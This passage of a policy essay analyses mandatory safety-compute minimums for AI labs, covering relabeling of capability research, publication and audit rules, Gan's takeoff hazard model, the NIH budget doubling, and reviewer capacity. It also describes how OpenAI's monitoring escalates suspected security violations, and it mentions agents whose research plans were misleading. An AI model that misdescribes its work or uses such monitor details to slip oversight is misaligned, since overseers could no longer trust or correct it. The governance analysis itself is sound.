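Relabeling capability research as safety research is probably the bigger temptation. A quarter of Anthropic's compute costs roughly $10 billion a year, or about $154,000 per project if it pays for 1,250 projects a week. Ten hours of human judgment at $150 an hour would add only $1,500 per project, or about $98 million a year. The lab would struggle to find enough qualified people, but their wages would be small by comparison. Relabeling a tenth of its safety compute would give the lab $1 billion worth of capability research a year.

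### Publishing all safety work

The AI Futures Project designed its publication rule mainly to prevent relabeling. By default, a company would have to publish the results and code of every project that counted toward its safety minimum. With advance approval, it could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would have full access to the records and would make sure that any capability progress became public.

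A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really safety research, which is hard partly because companies know far more about their work than regulators do. The AI Futures Project argues that a company using this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with all its competitors.

Part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because under a mandatory minimum the company pays for the compute even if it does honest safety research. Its temptation to do capability research instead depends on how much it would still gain after publishing the results. Suppose a better training method is worth $30 million to a company as a secret and $5 million once its rivals have it too. Publication removes most of the temptation, but the company still gains $5 million. The remaining gain could be close to zero if the method's only value is a lead over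 competitors. It could be larger if the method cuts everyone's costs, or if the company can use it for a few months before publishing.

Publication may also make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best production code out of experiments because they would have to publish it. They might study small public models or older methods instead, and the results might not transfer to the models they plan to release. In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, the work on small open models would be easy to publish. The test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was more relevant to Anthropic's products but would be much harder to publish in full without revealing production methods.

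More redactions would protect that kind of work but make relabeling easier to hide. The AI Futures Project is unsure how many to allow. Auditors would also have to spend time on each redaction request, and the most relevant projects would probably generate the most requests.

The rule does much less about work that is genuine but useless, because someone outside the company has to notice that it is useless. If three frontier companies each published 1,250 projects a week, it would take them about eight weeks to match the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. Checking each project for three hours would take 11,250 hours a week, the work of about 280 full-time reviewers. Many of the people qualified to do this already work at the companies.

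Publication would probably attract more scrutiny to relabeled capability research than to pointless safety research. Competitors have a strong commercial reason to search published work for better training methods, but hardly any reason to find out whether a rival's honesty experiment was worthless. Other outsiders could still use AI to find the most interesting projects without reading everything, and the risk of exposure would deter some companies from doing worthless research.

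### Auditors who classify the work

The AI Futures Project considers auditing a competitive alternative to the publication rule. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum based on those gains. Companies could use production code without publishing it, which would make the research more relevant. But auditors would have to distinguish safety from capability research, a difficult judgment that the publication rule avoids.

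Larsen and Dean describe how such an audit might work. For each research job, the company would record who owned it, which chips it used and when, the code and data, and any agents that launched it or that it launched. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its totals, an estimated error rate, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random, weighted by compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

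A sample of 30 would catch large-scale relabeling more reliably than small-scale. If 10% of the compute supposedly spent on other research really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the figure were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Somebody would still have to recognize the project from its description. That description could be misleading, as some of the agents' plans were in Anthropic's August experiment.

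Larsen and Dean don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They count misclassified capability research among the most worrying problems and note that it can happen without explicit deception. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than a safety minimum of 5%.

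Auditors also need to know that they are seeing all the compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could give auditors a false account of the computers they can see, or do prohibited work on computers they can't see. A safety minimum is somewhat less exposed to hidden compute than a cap on capability research, because a company can't get credit for safety work it hides. But hidden compute would still make the reported safety share too high.

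For this purpose, auditing seems better than publication when the most useful experiments involve production models, and publication seems better when auditors can't tell safety research from capabilities research. A regulator could combine them by requiring publication for most projects and reserving auditors' time for the sensitive ones. Auditors would still need to understand alignment research, so hiring them would mean competing with labs for the same scarce people.

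Neither approach would distinguish the lab that reads its results from the one that files them away, because both examine what the compute was for. An auditor could choose 20 projects at random and ask the staff in person what each one found and what the lab did about it. Staff at the lab that reads 200 of its 1,250 results would know about three of the 20 on average, with only a 3% chance of knowing none, while staff at the other lab would know none. The interviews might take a day or two, but they would work only if the regulator allowed a lab to leave 84% of its results unread. If the regulator demanded that researchers read everything, the honest lab would have to rush its reviews again.

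## How large the share should be, when to spend it and on what

The hypothetical lab from earlier can judge 200 projects a week, which take up 4% of its compute. A 25% share is useful to this lab only if it finds more people to judge projects or uses far more compute on each one. Both take time to arrange, but safety knowledge gained early helps with every later model, which is a strong argument for not waiting.

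### The case for spending early

The economist Gan makes this argument with a mathematical model of one lab. The lab is in an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

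Capability research raises the hazard, the monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI. Some hazard comes from each month that a capable model is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S). Each month, S grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the safety share. At a 5% share the bracket equals 1, and the hazard halves about every eight months. At 25% the bracket is 1.62, so five times the share makes learning 62% faster.

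Gan finds that when customers give up the compute for safety, the lab should use most of it early. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. Gan compares plans that each reduce the value of customers' service over the takeoff period by 11.5%, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Spending a constant 14.8% of compute on safety lowers this chance to 58%. Starting above a third and falling in steps to 5% lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the constant share lowers it to 16% and the early plan to 14%.

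Gan presents these as results of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also interprets the group as saying that a 12-month pause would lower the chance to 40%, and sets the speed of safety learning to match. The results depend heavily on that speed. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 98% at full speed and still 97% with a constant share of 14.5%.

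### Adding a limit on judgment

Gan's equations don't include human attention or the number of people doing the work. At a 5% share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a lab learns by studying the models it has deployed, and people presumably do much of that work. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Under these equations, returns diminish but never reach zero, so the lab can always learn faster by using more compute.

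Suppose instead that a shortage of judging hours stops the lab from learning any faster than it would at an 8% share, which is an invented figure. The first column of results below assumes no such limit, and its first three figures are Gan's. All the other figures come from the same equations.

| Safety share | Chance of catastrophe, no limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 75% |
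| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 69% |
| 26% for 12 months, then 5% | 52% | 70% |
| 5% for 12 months, then 25% | 68% | 73% |

Spending early is clearly best without the limit, but slightly worse than a constant share with it. This is because the lab pays for a year of compute that it can't learn from, then cuts the share to 5% when it could still have used 8%. A constant 8% share would also give 69%, and customers would lose about 3% of the value of their service instead of 11.5%.

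The last row is a crude version of the gradual increase in the AI Futures Project's plan, which starts low because safety compute might advance capabilities, not because reviewers are scarce. In Gan's equations, this delay makes the outcome much worse with or without the limit. But the equations treat the limit as fixed. If the lab could absorb far more after a year of hiring and building tests, a gradual increase would look better.

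The AI Futures Project also argues that time is worth more late in the takeoff period, when more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan mostly assumes that safety research stays equally productive throughout, but calculates that productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month to reverse the advice to spend early, and even that might not be enough. For comparison, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled in seven months, which is about 10% a month. Task completion is a poor measure of safety productivity, but growth above 5.5% a month is at least plausible if agents learn to judge research as well as do it.

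A strict limit on risk would make waiting harder. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so the lab would have to halve that risk 5.8 times before the deadline. At the learning speeds above, this would take about 47 months with a 5% share and 29 months with a 25% share. If the lab extended the 18 months to 30, even the 25% share would be only just enough.

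Slowing capability research gives people more time, while taking compute from customers does not. The case for slowing it is therefore stronger the more safety depends on people's time. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves its capability research finishes about four months later. At 2,000 judging hours a week, the delay adds roughly 36,000 hours of judgment before the most capable models arrive. Gan also finds that if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, additional safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use.

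### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known case of fast growth in research funding is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, its budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, and the size of the increase surprised researchers. *The writing on the wall* reports that the budget grew by close to 15% a year during this doubling, compared with an average of about 9% over the previous 28 years.

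The supply of trained people couldn't keep up, because a PhD takes years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that the rapid growth in postdoctoral researchers came largely from people trained abroad, and that permanent faculty jobs didn't grow to match. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* is somewhat more positive, reporting that the number of PhD faculty at medical schools rose 48% between 1993 and 2004 before leveling off.

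The worst trouble came when the growth stopped. Universities had expanded as if it would continue, and *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that demand for grants soon far exceeded the money available. The NIH's budget lost 22% of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that applicants rose from about 60,000 in the five years ending in 2003 to nearly 90,000 in the five ending in 2015. The number who received grants stayed near 27,500, so the proportion of applicants who succeeded fell from about 46% to 31%.

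*Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023) describes the effects of doubling the NIH's budget as mixed and recommends that any future increase come with money for experiments and evaluation. That seems like good advice for a safety share too, because safety compute would grow much faster than the NIH's budget did. If a lab's total compute doubles every six months, safety compute held at a constant 5% share grows ten times as fast as that budget. Raising the share from 5% to 25% over 18 months would multiply safety compute by 40.

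The NIH's experience is also a warning about spending early and then cutting back. In the 26% plan, safety compute falls by about four fifths after a year. The lab can turn off its agents, but it will have spent that year training reviewers. It could afford to keep them, since their pay is small compared with the cost of compute, but a rule that counts only compute gives it no reason to. The NIH evidence is mostly about careers and grants, so it doesn't show how much good research the sudden stop prevented.

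### More projects or larger ones

If the lab with a 25% share runs 200 projects instead of 1,250, each can have 6.25 times as much compute. At Anthropic's level of spending, that is nearly $1 million per project, or about $96,000 for each of its ten judging hours. Each week-long run in Anthropic's August experiment would cost about $56,000, so the average project would have to be about 17 times that size to use that compute.

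The value of this additional compute depends on how quickly its returns diminish. If value rises with the square root of compute, as in the part of Gan's learning formula that uses compute, each project becomes 2.5 times as valuable, whereas a thousand more projects would add nothing if nobody read them.

Replication is the easiest way to use more compute without using much more judgment. Running an experiment six times instead of once reduces the random error by about 60%, and the reviewer still has only one result to interpret. But all six runs share the same design, so if the experiment measures the wrong thing, replication makes the result more precise without correcting it.

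Broad testing is better at exposing that kind of mistake. People choose a set of models and benchmarks once, and agents use it to test every result. The August experiment is fairly strong evidence that this is worthwhile, because adding a few benchmarks exposed a high-scoring prompt-injection method that barely worked. More attempts at the same benchmarks helped much less.

Large experiments use the most compute per hour of human judging. For example, a lab could train two copies of a model nearly as capable as its best, one with a new safety method and one without, and have people judge a single comparison. Small experiments can mislead, as Anthropic's April trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed. That supports testing at full size, though it doesn't show that every project deserves it. Large experiments are also the easiest to abuse, because a lab could train its next product and call it a safety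 experiment.

Some evidence from the NIH favors spreading money more widely. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* proposes a limit on each scientist's funding, which would support about 10,500 more investigators. But the argument for many small projects is much weaker inside a lab full of agents than for a government funding independent scientists, because a new agent project uses up someone else's judgment, whereas a new investigator brings judgment as well as labor.

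### Monitoring

Monitoring can use a lot of compute while needing few people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token. It passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

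OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the amount varies widely between tasks. If monitored inference took up a quarter of a lab's compute, monitoring would take another 5% and could satisfy a 5% safety minimum by itself. At that rate it couldn't satisfy a 25% minimum, because even if the lab did nothing but run and monitor models, monitoring would take only a sixth of its compute.

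A regulator would have to decide whether monitoring counts toward the required share. Monitoring reduces risk directly, but it isn't research, and a lab that counted it could meet a low minimum without starting any alignment projects. Larsen and Dean list misuse classifiers separately from research. In their hypothetical example of a slowdown, the classifiers' share of compute rises from 4% to 11%.

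A lab could also exaggerate its monitoring needs by using a larger monitor than the job requires. An auditor could plant some bad behavior and check whether a smaller monitor catches as much of it. Separate minimums for monitoring and research would prevent either from taking the other's share, but the regulator would have to set two numbers instead of one.

### Paying for reviewers

The lab in the example would need 525 more qualified researchers to judge all 1,250 projects. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost $525 million, or about 1.3% of what Anthropic spends on compute. A rule could let labs count some of this pay toward the share. Labs could afford the salaries, but there may not be enough qualified people to hire. If every lab tried to hire them at once, the labs would mostly bid up pay and take researchers away from the universities and auditors that are supposed to check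 the labs' work.

Training new reviewers takes time from existing reviewers before it adds any. A senior researcher who spends four hours a week for a year on a junior colleague gives up about 200 hours. If the colleague can then judge research for 20 hours a week, the lab recovers that time in ten weeks. This works well if training takes a year and the takeoff period is still some way off, but badly if training takes as long as a PhD.

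If the rule counts reviewers' pay, a lab could call its managers reviewers or hire people who approve everything. Planting errors in the work under review would be an easy way to expose people who approve everything. The regulator could then count only the pay of reviewers who catch a reasonable share of the errors.

### Giving compute to outside groups

The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits. These groups have their own experts and may produce more independent evidence than another study from the same lab would. As a small example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for each safety project on models with public weights. One percentage point of Anthropic's compute would fund 8,000 such grants a year, so outside groups would soon run out of judging hours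 too. Some of the most relevant experiments would also require giving these groups access to the lab's own models, which creates security risks.

Donations could make these groups more dependent on the companies they study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) already worries that AI safety relies on money from employees of frontier labs and from donors with large investments in AI. A group that also got its compute from a lab might hesitate to criticize that lab.

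A company could exploit the rule by choosing friendly recipients, donating its oldest chips, or valuing credits at list prices well above what they cost to provide. To prevent this, an independent body could choose the recipients, and the regulator could count the chip-hours those recipients use, adjusted for chip quality.

### Saving compute for later

A lab that can't use its share yet could sell the chip time to customers and owe the same amount to safety research later. This would remove the pressure to invent projects before a deadline. The NIH couldn't do this while its budget was doubling, because it had to spend each year's money within the year. However, waiting would delay learning, and judging by the table above, that delay could be serious if the lab could have used the compute.

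The debt also has to grow with the lab's compute. Suppose a lab postpones 10% of its compute for one month, and its total compute quadruples over the next year. If it owes a fixed number of chip-hours, it can then clear the debt with only 2.5% of a month's compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had the same weakness. A regulator could avoid this problem by recording the debt in percentage points instead of chip-hours.

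A lab could still claim year after year that it had too few reviewers. An expiry date on unused compute would help. For example, any compute a lab hadn't used within a year could go to outside groups.

### Counting only reviewed work

A regulator could give credit only for projects that a qualified person has examined and signed off on. This would reward a lab for hiring reviewers, which a plain compute minimum doesn't. The closest existing proposal is probably Larsen and Dean's disclosure, which would describe a random sample of projects but wouldn't require anyone inside the company to have read the results.

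The obvious way to cheat is to sign without reading. A lab could also bundle fifty experiments into one "project" with a single signature, or repeat a reviewed experiment many more times than it needs to. Repetition is especially tempting because credit is still measured in compute. In the running example, 200 reviewed projects of ordinary size earn credit for only 4% of compute, so the lab could reach 25% by making every project use 6.25 times as much compute. The extra runs would sometimes be good science, and an auditor would need to understand the experiment to judge whether they were.

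Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their compute figures through a channel with penalties for false reports, ideally the same legal liability that applies to financial disclosures. That liability could also apply to reviewers' signatures. It would make reviewers more careful, but they might also approve less and spend more time documenting each decision. A demanding review standard is meant to protect the hours available for judging research, and this extra work would use up some of them.

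Westover and Sheffield raise a related problem, which is that any special category for safety work may be hard to police. They want a definition of capability research that holds up even when companies change or redescribe their projects to avoid it, and they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to enforce. Dropping it would protect a cap on capability research, but a safety minimum can't work without some definition of safety work.

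### Choosing the size

A large safety minimum makes more sense as a way to slow capability research than as a way to get more safety research done, but regulators can slow capability research without one. The AI Futures Project notes that a high enough minimum for serving customers would do it. A split of 85% for customers, 10% for safety and 5% for capability research would leave capability research as little compute as the group's full plan does, and the lab would be under less pressure to fill a safety quota. If the lab found good uses for more than 10%, and the rule allowed it, the lab could take the extra compute from the customers' share.

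IFP has proposed a similarly flexible policy. Once automated research passed a threshold of severe risk, the policy would encourage companies to move resources from the risky work to wider use of AI, safer research methods, or strengthening society against AI's harms. A lab with too few reviewers could then serve customers instead of running pointless safety projects. But serving customers pays better than safety research, so a company might do very little safety work unless the rule also set a minimum.

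The minimum could rise on a fixed schedule, with model capability (as ptd proposes), or when a lab shows that it can use more. Capability is a reasonable guide to how much safety research the world needs, but not to how much a particular lab can absorb. If the rule depended only on what the lab can absorb, the lab could keep its obligation low by never hiring reviewers. Regulators could base the size of the obligation on capability and let the lab meet it in several ways, including paying reviewers, running larger experiments and donating compute.

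Gan suggests that choosing the share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be can add little risk. Across ten versions of the model in which safety work doesn't also advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best constant share chosen with full knowledge, at the same 11.5% cost to customers. When safety work does advance capability, the difference can reach about 6 points. None of these versions includes a limit on human judgment. With such a limit, too high a share may not raise the modeled risk, but customers still pay for compute from which the lab learns nothing.
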